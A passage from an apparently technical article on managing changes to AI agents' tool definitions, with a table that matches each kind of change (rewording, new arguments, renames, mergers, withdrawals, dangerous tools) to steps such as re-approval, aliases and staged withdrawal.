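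Narrow tools did create more work. The shop changed one definition, wrote two and retired one, and each came with prompts, rules and tests. That work is manageable for an agent with ten tools, but it is a serious burden for a public server with hundreds of tools and thousands of unknown users, where old names can pile up as they have with GitHub's 25 aliases and the ones GitLab cannot remove. Merging tools reduces the provider's work, but users then have to check whether the merged tool can do more than the one they approved.

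The classification determines how much of this work a change needs:

| Kind of change | Required step |
|---|---|
| Reworded description | Test with agents on whole tasks, because the model may plan differently |
| New result field | Add it to the existing tool and leave the old fields alone |
| New optional argument with no effect on authority | Add it to the existing tool, then test |
| New argument or value that widens authority | Ask for approval again, or create a separate tool |
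| Changed default, or new meaning for an existing field | Use a new name, or add an argument that callers must set to get the new behaviour |
| New required argument | Use a new name, run both tools for a time, then withdraw the old one |
| Rename with the same arguments and effects | Add an alias, and check that it also works for saved settings and rules |
| Merger of several tools | Ask again wherever a user had approved only some of them |
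| Action split off into its own tool | Move each caller, because an alias can't change the arguments |
| Planned withdrawal | Hide the tool, refuse late calls with a pointer to the replacement, delete the rules, then delete the handler |
| Dangerous tool | Block the handler or credential first, cancel pending calls, then change the list |
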